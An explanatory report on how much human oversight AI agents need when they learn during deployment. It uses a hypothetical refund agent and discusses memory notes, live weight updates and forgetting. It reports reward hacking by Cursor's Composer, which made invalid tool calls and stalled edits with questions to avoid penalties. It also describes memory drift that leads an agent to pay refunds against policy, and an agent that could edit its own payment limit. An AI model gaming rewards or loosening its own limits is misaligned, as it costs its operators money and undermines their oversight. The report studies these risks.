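# How much human oversight do autonomous AI agents need when they learn in deployment?

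## Agents, learning in deployment, and human oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment system. Human oversight of an agent means deciding what it may do, watching what it does, and stepping in when it goes wrong. Most agents in use run on a model that doesn't change between releases, so developers can expect the version they tested to behave the same way months later. Other agents keep learning while they work. Their behavior may drift from what developers saw in testing, and the oversight that suited them at first may no longer be suitable.

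### What an agent is

An AI agent takes a goal and works towards it, whereas a chatbot replies to a message and waits for the next one. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent as having two parts. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, interprets the goal and turns it into a plan. The software around the model, which engineers call the scaffold, then carries out the plan through tools, stored files and outside services. Someone who gives an agent a goal therefore hands over both the work and the discretion over how to do it, and the agent may do it in a way the person didn't intend.

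No sharp line separates an agent from other software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an inventory of agents in use, counts a system only if it can do most of its tasks independently, though it may still rely on a person for critical decisions. Some products run unattended for long stretches. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, OpenAI's Dots connect to more than 4,000 apps and keep working on a project between a user's check-ins.

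Companies already use AI agents for routine customer service, often with disappointing results. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders for Sinch, which sells communications software. Nearly two-thirds said their organisations had agents in operation, and 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent because of governance failures. The share was 81% among firms that claimed fully mature safeguards. Sinch attributes the higher share to better detection, which is plausible, but the figures do not show whether these firms had more failures or were better at finding them.

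### A refund agent

An online shop might use an agent to handle 200 refund requests a day. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's refund policy, and may ask for a photo of the damage. Then it pays the refund, refuses it, or passes the case to a member of staff. It can pay up to $100 without asking anyone.

After each case, the agent writes itself a short note about, for example, which courier tends to lose parcels, which explanation settled a dispute, or which decision a manager reversed. It rereads these notes when a similar case comes in. The model behind the agent has not changed since release, but the shop's supplier is considering adjusting it from time to time based on customers' reactions, such as the star ratings they leave at the end of a conversation.

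The shop is imaginary, but researchers have built this kind of note-keeping for customer-service agents, and at least one software company already adjusts a deployed model based on its users' reactions.

### Train, freeze, test, release

A neural network's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine how it responds to an input. During training, the developer repeatedly runs the network on examples or practice tasks, scores the results and makes small changes to the weights to improve its performance. After training, the network is a frozen model, meaning its weights do not change until the next release. Evaluators test this frozen version, and then the developer releases it.

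Deployment is the period after release in which a system does real work for users, inside or outside the company that built it. A coding agent that writes software for its developer's own staff is in deployment even if no customer has used it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the freezing step is easy to overlook and that the rest of the sequence depends on it. The model does not learn while people are using it. Developers do collect user feedback, but they use it to train a later version, which goes through its own tests before release. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, explains why freezing matters for testing. A language model's output is partly random, but in the standard picture every copy of a frozen model has the same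 distribution of outputs for a given input, regardless of user or date. A test of one copy is therefore evidence about every copy, even months later.

The practice of training a system and then stopping its learning before deployment is older than language models. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call it "train-then-fix" and trace it through the history of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained extensively beforehand and did not learn during the match. This did little harm because the rules of Go do not change. The rules at a refund desk can change, so an agent working there is more limited by being unable to learn.

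### Learning in deployment

Learning in deployment means lasting changes to an agent that result from its own work after release. The research literature calls it continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives a formal version, which amounts to

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $s$ is whatever else the agent carries from one task to the next, such as memories and skills. The experience $e_n$ is a record of what the agent did and the feedback it received, and $U_n$ is the procedure that turns this experience into a change. For the refund agent, $e_n$ might be yesterday's 200 conversations and their outcomes. At present only $s$ changes, because the agent writes notes while its weights stay fixed. If the supplier goes ahead, $\theta$ will change too.

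The definition excludes adaptation within a single conversation. An agent takes account of what the customer wrote three messages ago, but it loses that information when the session closes. (Pacchiardi and colleagues do count this, as the weakest of three levels of continual learning.) The definition also excludes new versions that a developer trains and ships, because those changes, though lasting, do not result automatically from the agent's own work.

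Writers disagree about whether stored notes count as learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative counts only changes to the model's weights and treats memory as lookup, much like reading a document. Pacchiardi and colleagues and *Continual Learning Exam* include stored notes. The broader definition is better for oversight, because a note such as "customers who mention a birthday always get a refund" can alter future payments as surely as a change to the weights can. The narrower definition still captures a real difference, since a manager can delete a bad note, but nobody yet has a reliable way to remove one bad habit from a network's weights.

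### Why people want it

A frozen agent does not improve with use. If it mishandles a case and a member of staff corrects it, the correction has no lasting effect unless somebody rewrites the agent's instructions or trains a new version. Behdin and colleagues name four kinds of change that can occur during deployment, all of which would affect the refund desk. The agent's own actions can alter its surroundings, as when easy refunds attract more claims. Conditions can change for outside reasons, as when the shop switches to a courier that loses parcels. The goal itself can change, as when the owner tightens the policy after a bad quarter. And the agent can encounter something that no training set contained, such as a new type of fraud. They grant that some systems have no need to learn on the job. For example, a checkers program that provably plays perfectly will not win more games by learning.

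Learning in deployment can improve an agent's performance greatly, at least in a test. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested a customer-service agent with frozen weights on 97 simulated banking tasks, four times each. All versions of the agent could search about 700 policy documents. One version kept nothing between attempts. A second was told after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, and it wrote itself a rule in a store of notes. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of the version without memory. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Its success rate was 2.6 times that of the version without memory, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the version without memory never solved. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised success from about 25% of attempts to about 40%.

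There are three reasons to treat these results with caution. The experimenters work for the company behind the memory system. The agent saw each task four times, so it could meet a case whose answer it had just written down. The verdicts were also always right, whereas a shop relies on star ratings, and a customer who did not deserve a refund may give one star to a correct decision.

Changing the weights of a working model is rarer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes software for programmers, describes a coding model that learns from its users. The company collects reactions to the current version, computes new weights from them, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. The company reports modest gains from a comparison on live users, with the share of edits that stayed in the code rising by 2.28% and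 dissatisfied follow-up messages falling by 3.13%. Learning in deployment can still raise revenue. Behdin and colleagues cite a system at the ride-hailing firm Lyft that learned from each match of driver and rider and brought in over $30 million extra a year. Lyft's engineers said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive trials before using it worldwide.

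### The same agent after six months

On release day the shop tests its agent with an empty set of notes. Six months later the agent has handled some 36,000 requests. Suppose several early customers got a refund and left warm reviews. The notes now link refunds with happy customers, and the agent begins to offer money to people who only wanted to know where their parcel was. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses almost this case to illustrate how memory can cause an agent to misbehave. Other notes may have the opposite effect. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for faulty memories, includes a rule, based on a forum claim, that automatically declines refund-only requests from any account with a return rate above 15%. An agent with both habits would overpay some customers and wrongly refuse others, and its average payout might look normal. If the supplier has also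 started to adjust the model's weights using star ratings, refusals will tend to lower its reward even when they are correct, so it may refuse less and less. This can happen without an attacker. At about 200 requests a day, a rise in approvals from 60% to 70% would mean 20 more refunds a day, none of them unusual enough to attract attention.

Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, presents a case like this as real: a customer talked an agent into a refund against policy and left a glowing review, and the agent then began to grant refunds more freely. His account is second-hand, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. Learning can lead to drift, a gradual change in behaviour over many updates, but it can also improve the agent, which may by now recognise the courier's usual failures, apply the policy more accurately than it did at release and bother the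 staff less. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that learning could keep a model up to date and suit it to its user, but could also make a previously safe model behave unsafely.

### Four jobs of oversight

Oversight of the refund agent involves four jobs. Someone has to decide which tools the agent may use, how much it may pay and which cases it must hand over. Someone also has to check what it has learned, by reading new notes or by testing the model again after its weights change. The third job is to watch what the agent does, through logs, alerts and samples of conversations. The fourth is to stop or correct it, which may mean pausing it, reversing a payment or rolling it back to an earlier saved version.

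Passi and Singh, who studied agents at work in a computational biology laboratory, divide oversight into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it runs and auditing it afterwards. Checking what the agent has learned does not belong to any single stage, and a fully frozen agent needs little of it between releases. These jobs also depend on each other. Passi and Singh observe that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

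There are two common arrangements for human oversight. With a *human in the loop*, a person approves each action before it happens. With a *human on the loop*, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. JumpCloud's *Human-in-the-Loop vs. Human-on-the-Loop Architectures*, a software vendor's guide, says that approval limits the whole system to human reaction time, while supervision lets one person look after several agents. At the refund desk, checking each request for three minutes would take ten hours a day, which is more than one full-time job and leaves little reason to have the agent.

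Supervision also has a drawback, because mistakes happen before anyone reacts. Entrepreneur retells the case of a large American retailer whose email bot sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours, or over 50 a minute. The bot had not learned anything wrong, but its speed let an error in its instructions reach thousands of customers. Many shops would mix the arrangements, as the $100 limit does, with the agent paying small refunds under supervision and a person approving the large ones.

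Both terms usually refer to actions, but they apply to learning too. A manager could approve each new note before the agent uses it, or let notes take effect immediately and review them every Friday. The distinction between actions and learning matters because a person can approve every large refund without ever seeing the note that caused the agent to recommend it.

### The question

Does an agent that learns need more oversight than an equally capable one that does not, of what kind, and for how long?

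The agents must be equally capable for the comparison to be fair. Learning tends to make an agent more capable, and people give capable agents more to do, so a learning agent might need closer oversight simply because it has access to more money. We should therefore compare two refund agents with the same tools, the same $100 limit and the same success rate on release day, only one of which changes afterwards.

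An agent that learns in deployment is not obviously worse than a frozen one. A frozen agent repeats its mistakes until somebody intervenes, and its test results become outdated as customers, couriers and frauds change. But its mistakes stay the same long enough for people to find them, while a learning agent can develop new ones that nobody has tested for. Which is worse may depend on whether learning changes a readable note or a set of weights, how far a change can go, and whether anyone can undo it.

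An employer supervises a new clerk closely and eases off as the clerk builds up a good record. An agent that does not learn in deployment can build up a record in much the same way. But if an agent has changed over the course of 36,000 cases, part of its record belongs to earlier versions, and it is an open question how much credit the present version should get for their good conduct.

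## How an agent can learn after release

By the time the refund agent has handled 36,000 cases, its notes, tools, model weights and the software around the model may all have changed. Deleting a bad note is much easier than removing a bad habit from the weights, so how hard a learning agent is to oversee depends a good deal on which of these parts its learning changes.

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of learning: within a session's context, through a memory store, and by changing the system's parameters, which for a language model are mainly its weights. They also put changes to the agent's own architecture in the third level. For oversight, it makes sense to separate architecture changes from parameter changes, since a programmer can read a changed program but not a changed network.

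### Within a session

A language model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. During a conversation, the window fills with the customer's messages, the agent's replies and the results of its searches. The agent's later replies adapt to this text even though the model's weights don't change. *Continual Learning Exam* traces this kind of adaptation to 2020 research showing that a language model could adapt to many tasks from a few examples in its context.

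The adaptation ends with the session, so opening a new one undoes it. It can still go wrong during the session. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to models that become less accurate as the context grows very long, and to users who gradually weaken a model's refusals over many turns. A session at the refund desk lasts minutes, but a coding agent may keep one open for hours, which gives such problems more time to build up.

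### Through a memory store

A memory store is a set of notes, files or records that an agent writes and reads in later sessions. When a new case arrives at the refund desk, the scaffold searches the agent's store for notes that look relevant and copies them into the context window. The weights stay the same. A note influences the agent only when the search finds it, so a bad note about a rare kind of case can go unused for months before it affects a payment.

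Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system's output as a random draw from $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$, where $x$ is the request and $z_{s,t}$ is everything the system retains at turn $t$ of session $s$, including its memories and weights. In a frozen system, $z$ keeps its starting value. In an agent that keeps notes, $z$ changes with every case, so the same request can get one answer in March and another in June, and two shops that bought the same agent can end up with different refund policies.

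Notes can also reinforce themselves, because the notes already stored affect what the agent retrieves and writes next. At the refund desk, a note that links refunds with warm reviews leads the agent to grant more refunds, which bring more warm reviews and then more notes of the same kind.

Anyone with access to an agent's memory store can read notes written in plain language, but some stores hold numbers instead. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on the risks of learning agents, mentions a method called Cartridges, which stores neural activations (the values a network computes as it processes a text). The essay suggests that these may still be easier to interpret than most of a model's internals, because each corresponds to a known piece of text.

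Deleting a bad note may not undo its effects. Under the definition in *Continual Learning Exam*, the experience behind an update can include records from earlier updates. If the agent has already written a general rule based on the bad note, that rule stays in the store after the note is deleted.

### Through tools and scaffold

An agent that can write code can also add to its own tools. The refund agent might write a small program that works out partial refunds for damaged sets, and keep it for later cases. Or it might revise the scaffold so that it asks for a photo before it looks up the order. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general move from fixed sets of tools to libraries of skills that agents build for themselves, and from fixed rules of behaviour to rules that agents refine through feedback. Some research systems go further,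 such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, which rewrites its own code.

A programmer can read such changes and restore the previous version of the code, but a shop manager probably cannot. The changes affect what an agent can do as well as what it tends to do. If the $100 limit is a line in the scaffold and the agent can edit the scaffold, it can change the limit. It cannot change a limit inside the payment system, where it has no write access.

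The table sets these routes beside changes to the weights.

| What changes | What goes in | How long it lasts | Who can read it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Messages, replies and tool results from the current session | Until the session ends | Anyone with the transcript | Start a new session |
| Memory store | Notes, files or records from past sessions | Until someone deletes or overwrites them | Anyone with access, if the notes are in plain language | Delete the note and whatever the agent derived from it |
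| Tools and scaffold | New or revised code and instructions | Until someone replaces them | A programmer | Restore the earlier code |
| Weights | Rewards or examples from many sessions | Until later training changes them | Nobody directly; testers can only observe behaviour | Load an earlier version, which also discards everything useful learned since |

None of these remedies reverses a payment that the agent has already made.

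### A weight update, step by step

An agent's weights can change through use. Cursor, for example, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. It first used this approach on Tab, a simpler product that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab is hardly an agent, since it proposes one edit at a time, but *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains the mathematics clearly.

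The cycle starts with data. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day when Jain described it, and each Composer cycle uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

Next, the company turns reactions into numbers. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. In Jain's example an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

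$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above 25%. Nobody has to tell the model what the chance is. (The real reward is more complicated and takes account of, among other things, the size of the suggestion.)

A reaction is only a rough sign of what a user thinks. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which re-creates Cursor's loop with open software, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds, even when the programmer has left to answer the phone.

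The third step computes the new weights. The model is a policy $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in situation $s$ when the weights are $\theta$. The aim is to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$, and a result called the policy gradient theorem shows in which direction to move the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta)\, R(s,a)\right].$$

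For each action the model took, the developer finds the change in weights that would have made that action more likely and multiplies it by the reward $R$. The update is the average of these results over many actions. It makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely.

A toy version of the refund agent shows how such updates add up. A single weight $\theta$ sets the chance of approving a refund, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The supplier rewards an approval with +1 and a refusal with −1, a crude stand-in for star ratings, whether or not the customer deserved the money. The expected gradient is then $2p(1-p)$, or 0.48 when the agent approves 60% of requests. With a step size of 0.1, one update raises the approval rate from 60% to about 61%, which few people would notice. Ten updates raise it to just over 70%, which takes about two days at Composer's fastest pace of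 one update every five hours. A smaller step size would slow the change but not alter its direction.

In the fourth step, Cursor runs each new version of Composer through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant declines. If the results are good, the company releases the new version, and the cycle begins again.

The method creates pressure to release quickly. The theorem holds only for actions that the current version took, so after each update the old data no longer quite match the current version. The company has to release the new version to users to get fresh data. Jain says that releasing a version of Tab and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and thinks this could be much faster. Jackson and colleagues add that, for Composer, training on stale data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it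 helps. Longer testing before each release would therefore make the learning worse as well as slower.

### What Composer learned by mistake

A model trained on rewards may find ways to earn them that its developer did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues report two cases, one of which involved invalid tool calls. Cursor's model, Composer, often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call, so such a call could never bring a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

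The other case was harder to spot, because the behaviour looked reasonable. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it did not write could not count against it. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

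Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also more likely to be caught, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. This is fair for a coding tool, whose users suffer from its failures. It is less reassuring at a refund desk, because a customer who receives $80 by mistake has no reason to complain, and the star ratings don't reflect the shop's loss.

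### Catastrophic forgetting

Even with a perfect reward, an update can damage skills it was not meant to change. A network does not keep separate weights for each task, so the weights that help it settle courier disputes may also help it recognise fraud. Training on the disputes changes those weights and may make the model worse at recognising fraud. Researchers call a sharp loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

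Hou and colleagues review the evidence on forgetting in language models. Luo and colleagues found that domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as they trained models on a series of new instructions. The decline was worse in larger models among those they tested, which had 1 to 7 billion weights. These results do not show how much a far larger model would forget. Zheng and colleagues found that some of the apparent loss was recoverable because the model still had the knowledge but no longer applied it to the task properly. Keeping the lowest layers of the network fixed prevented most of this apparent loss.

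Elastic weight consolidation is one of the best-known remedies. It lets the weights move during new training but charges a price for moving those that mattered for the old tasks. If $A$ is the old task and $B$ the new one, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2.$$

The first term is the loss on the new task, which measures how badly the model does it. In the second term, $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on the old task, and $F_i$ measures how much that weight mattered for the old task. The developer estimates $F_i$, known as the Fisher information, by measuring how strongly the model's output probabilities on old examples respond to a small change in the weight. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

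Suppose the new task would pull two weights from 0 to 1, each with a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_i - 1)^2$, and $\lambda = 1$. Each weight settles at $1/(1+F_i)$. A weight with $F_i = 9$ moves a tenth of the way, while one with $F_i = 0.1$ moves about nine tenths. The model therefore learns the new task mostly by changing weights that mattered little for the old one.

The formula can be justified in probability theory by treating what the old data imply about the weights as the starting belief for the new task. Elastic weight consolidation approximates this belief with a bell curve for each weight, centred on its old value and narrow if the weight was important. The logarithm of a bell curve gives the squared penalty. The approximation ignores how weights work together. The method also protects only what somebody thought to measure. If the old examples contain no polite but firm refusals,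 $F_i$ will be low for the weights behind them, and training on star ratings can gradually weaken these refusals with little penalty.

A developer can also reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data. Hou and colleagues cite experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues in which a small share of old text kept forgetting close to negligible in models of up to 10 billion weights. Training on a model's own recent actions, as Cursor does, also tends to cause less forgetting than training on data from elsewhere. But no remedy lets a developer assume that an update changed only what it was supposed to change.

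### Products that learn now

Most learning in products today happens through the memory store. Chatbots such as ChatGPT keep memories from one session to the next, and coding agents keep text files. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a file called CLAUDE.md for facts and rules about a project and a file called SKILL.md for instructions on a particular kind of task. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the introduction to the series that contains the essay on risks, counts both memories and text files as early forms of learning in deployment. But a rule that a programmer types into a file is an ordinary instruction, while a rule that the agent adds after a failed attempt is something it has learned. The same file may hold both kinds of rule, and a reader may not be able to tell them apart.

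Composer, as Cursor described it in March 2026, is the clearest case of an agent whose model's weights are repeatedly updated through live use. Jain reports that Tab's retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These are the company's own figures. Both products work in a field where feedback is plentiful and quick, and Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but more informative because users will be judging finished results.

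Learning in deployment is hard to distinguish from frequent releases. Every Composer user works with a frozen model between updates. For a competing feature in its Copilot assistant, GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month, partly in response to feedback from developers. It tests each candidate offline, has its own staff use it and runs a live experiment before release. The two companies differ less in technique than in how much of the cycle they automate and how much time they leave for tests.

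Other companies can now buy such a cycle. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory connects a customer's copy of an open model to the customer's working software, gathers data on the model's performance and retrains it automatically. One client, Harvey, uses the platform to train models to analyse contracts. The founders say their approach is safer than unsupervised self-improvement because people keep control of the training process.

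As of late November 2026, no laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights change through its own use, though research has come closer. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that Google Research publicised in October, in which a model alternates between "wake" and "sleep". While awake, it holds new information in short-term components. During sleep, it takes no input, moves the information into dormant weights so that old facts are not overwritten, and practises on examples it generates itself. In a test where the model learned a series of unfamiliar languages, it forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones.

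In November, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of them directly. According to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model received its own weights, a set of mathematics practice problems and a programming workspace, and could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting it. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Nobody had yet replicated the result, and the researchers want a person to approve every model such a process produces.

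Future agents may well combine these routes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studied learning through context and learning through weights together, and its findings suggest that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses its stored experience. The manager at the refund desk would then no longer be able to predict what the agent will do just by reading its notes, because it may respond differently to the same note after an update to its weights.

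### Bounded, legible, private

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* names three properties that affect how risky a learning agent is: whether its updates are bounded, whether they are legible, and whether its memories belong to one instance or to many. All three are matters of degree.

An update is bounded if it cannot move the agent more than a set distance from the version that was tested. The limit has to apply to the total distance. In the toy example, no single update moved the approval rate by much more than one percentage point, so a rule against larger steps would have allowed all ten. The developer also has to choose what to measure. The number of changed weights seems to be a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. In an experiment by Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues, which The Rio Times also reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's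 weights, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. A limit on behaviour is more relevant. For example, a rule could allow the agent's decisions to differ from the original ones in at most 15 of 500 fixed test cases, though it would cover only the kinds of cases in the set.

An update is legible if a person or a monitor can read and understand it. The refund agent's notes are legible, while the supplier's changes to the weights would be opaque. But even a manager who can understand each note may not have time to read 200 new ones a day. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* favours text for its legibility but warns that if everything an agent has learned is in files, the agent can easily copy them to other agents.

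An update can be private to one instance or shared by many. The essay gives an early example of sharing, in which several Claude Code agents work on one task and read the same CLAUDE.md file. Sharing spreads a mistake to every instance at once, but it also leaves only one version to test and roll back. If 500 shops each let their agent keep its own notes, there are 500 different agents to check after six months. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every change when the system adapts often and separately to each user.

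The refund agent's updates are now legible and private. They are only loosely bounded, because enough bad notes could lead the agent to approve almost any refund up to $100, but emptying the memory store restores exactly the agent that the shop tested. If the supplier starts to adjust the weights, the updates will be opaque and almost certainly shared. Jackson and colleagues found that live training needs large batches of data because the rewards are noisy. One shop produces only about 40 conversations in five hours, so the supplier would have to pool ratings from many shops. A shop with a strict refund policy would then receive weights shaped partly by customers of more generous shops. Its manager could not read the change, and she could not remove it for her own shop without giving up the rest of the update.

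## What such agents still need, and when they are expected

The refund agent's supplier would have to pool ratings from many shops because, with current training methods, an agent learns little from each conversation. A new clerk would need far fewer conversations to learn from. Learning from few examples is one of several abilities that agents lack or have only in part. Forecasts of when agents will learn well on the job range from 2026 to about 2040.

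### Eight limitations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, asked experts what prevents current systems from automating most cognitive labour, the work people do mainly with their minds. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, lists eight limitations as of September 2025. AISI's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), groups them under six headings. Four of the headings cover one limitation each. Systems did poorly on tasks whose results are hard to check, on tasks that take people a long time and in messy surroundings, and they produced few original insights. "Reliability" covers both plain errors and misplaced confidence, and "adaptability" covers both taking in the context of a particular job and continuing to learn after release. Most of the experts thought that scaling up today's language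 models could be enough, so the list gives less weight to people who think the whole approach is wrong.

Agents have improved by different amounts on these limitations since then. Progress has been clearest on long tasks. As an example of agents struggling in messy surroundings, AISI pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. A year later, *Continual Learning Exam* gave agents professional assignments with 19 simulated office applications and real files that included duplicates and contradictions. The best agent completed just under half of the assignments, so messy work is still difficult for agents, but the two tests are too different to give a rate of progress.

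Progress on tasks with hard-to-check results is difficult to measure, because a benchmark needs answers that somebody can check. AISI suggested that winning an essay prize would count as evidence of progress. *Continual Learning Exam* grades work against 16,125 criteria, each with a single expected outcome, so a high score would be weak evidence of taste or long-term strategy. The same problem arises at the refund desk, where a manager can check in a minute whether a refusal followed the policy, but may not learn for a year whether it drove away a loyal customer.

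Agents have become better at taking in the context of a job, partly through memory stores. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models through 346 rounds of tasks with several kinds of memory, and every model did better with each kind than with none. Most of AISI's experts saw the lack of original insight as a major shortcoming, and agents built to write scientific papers had generally recycled existing ideas. That judgement is over a year old, and agents now carry out more of the research process. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), each task is a full cycle of machine-learning research, in which the agent forms hypotheses, writes and runs code, and chooses among its own solutions on a fixed budget. The benchmark measures whether earlier projects help with later ones. However, an agent can complete such a cycle without having a new idea.

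The remaining limitations matter most for an agent that learns in deployment, because it has to stay reliable over long periods, learn from few examples, judge its own work correctly and keep the skills it already has.

### Reliability over long tasks

Small errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 90% of the time.

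The best-known measure of progress here is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

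The horizon also seems to be growing faster. In 2025 AISI cited a doubling time of about seven months and noted that, on this trend, agents would be able to do month-long tasks by 2030. METR (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) gives about four months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80% of the time. If the horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach 160 hours, roughly a working month, around the middle of 2027.

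Several things limit what these figures can support. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the starting point of that calculation is uncertain. The tasks come mainly from software engineering. And succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate per hour of work. With a horizon of $h$ hours, its chance of completing a task of $t$ hours is

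$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

If $h$ is 16 hours, the agent succeeds 90% of the time only on tasks of up to about 2.4 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. These numbers are rough because real agents may not fail at a constant rate, but they show why an agent with a long horizon can still need somebody to check its work.

A time horizon also doesn't measure what the agent retains. A frozen model could finish a 16-hour task today and begin the same task tomorrow with no memory of it. The refund agent, by contrast, closes each case in minutes, but a wrong note from March can still affect payments in June.

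### Learning from few examples

People can learn much of a job from a few dozen cases and some remarks from colleagues. AI systems need several orders of magnitude more experience on most tasks, according to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026).

This matters less where agents can easily get experience. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that developers can set a thousand copies of a model to work on the same programming problem, score the results and repeat. He calls such tasks "grindable". Ordering something on a website is just as easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. He thinks this is one reason why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding. Developers can get around this obstacle by building imitation websites, but they cannot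 build an imitation election campaign or court case that gives the same feedback as a real one, which happens only once and may take months to produce a result.

The refund desk is somewhere in between. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a new way of explaining refusals raises the share of satisfied customers from 60% to 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of conversations it needs with each explanation is about

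$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.65 \times 0.35)}{(0.65-0.60)^2} \approx 1{,}470.$$

That makes about 2,900 conversations in all, or 15 days at 200 a day, to settle one small question. No learning method can settle it with fewer if ratings are the only evidence. A clerk would settle it faster by using other evidence, such as a manager's remark that customers hate the phrase "as per our policy".

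Language models can also use such a remark while it is in their context, and they have quickly become better at learning within a session. The ARC Prize Foundation's test ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve, and measures how well it picks up the skills it needs there. *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that the best AI system at release scored about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported that this model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up. The remaining difficulty is making such learning last beyond the session.

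### Judging its own work

An agent that learns without a teacher has to tell its successes from its failures. In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. He argued that an AI could do the same, but its judgments of its own work would have to stay accurate even while training pushed it to get favorable ones. Greenblatt considered AI systems worse than people at judging their own work and at learning from few examples, but thought both gaps were differences of degree and were narrowing.

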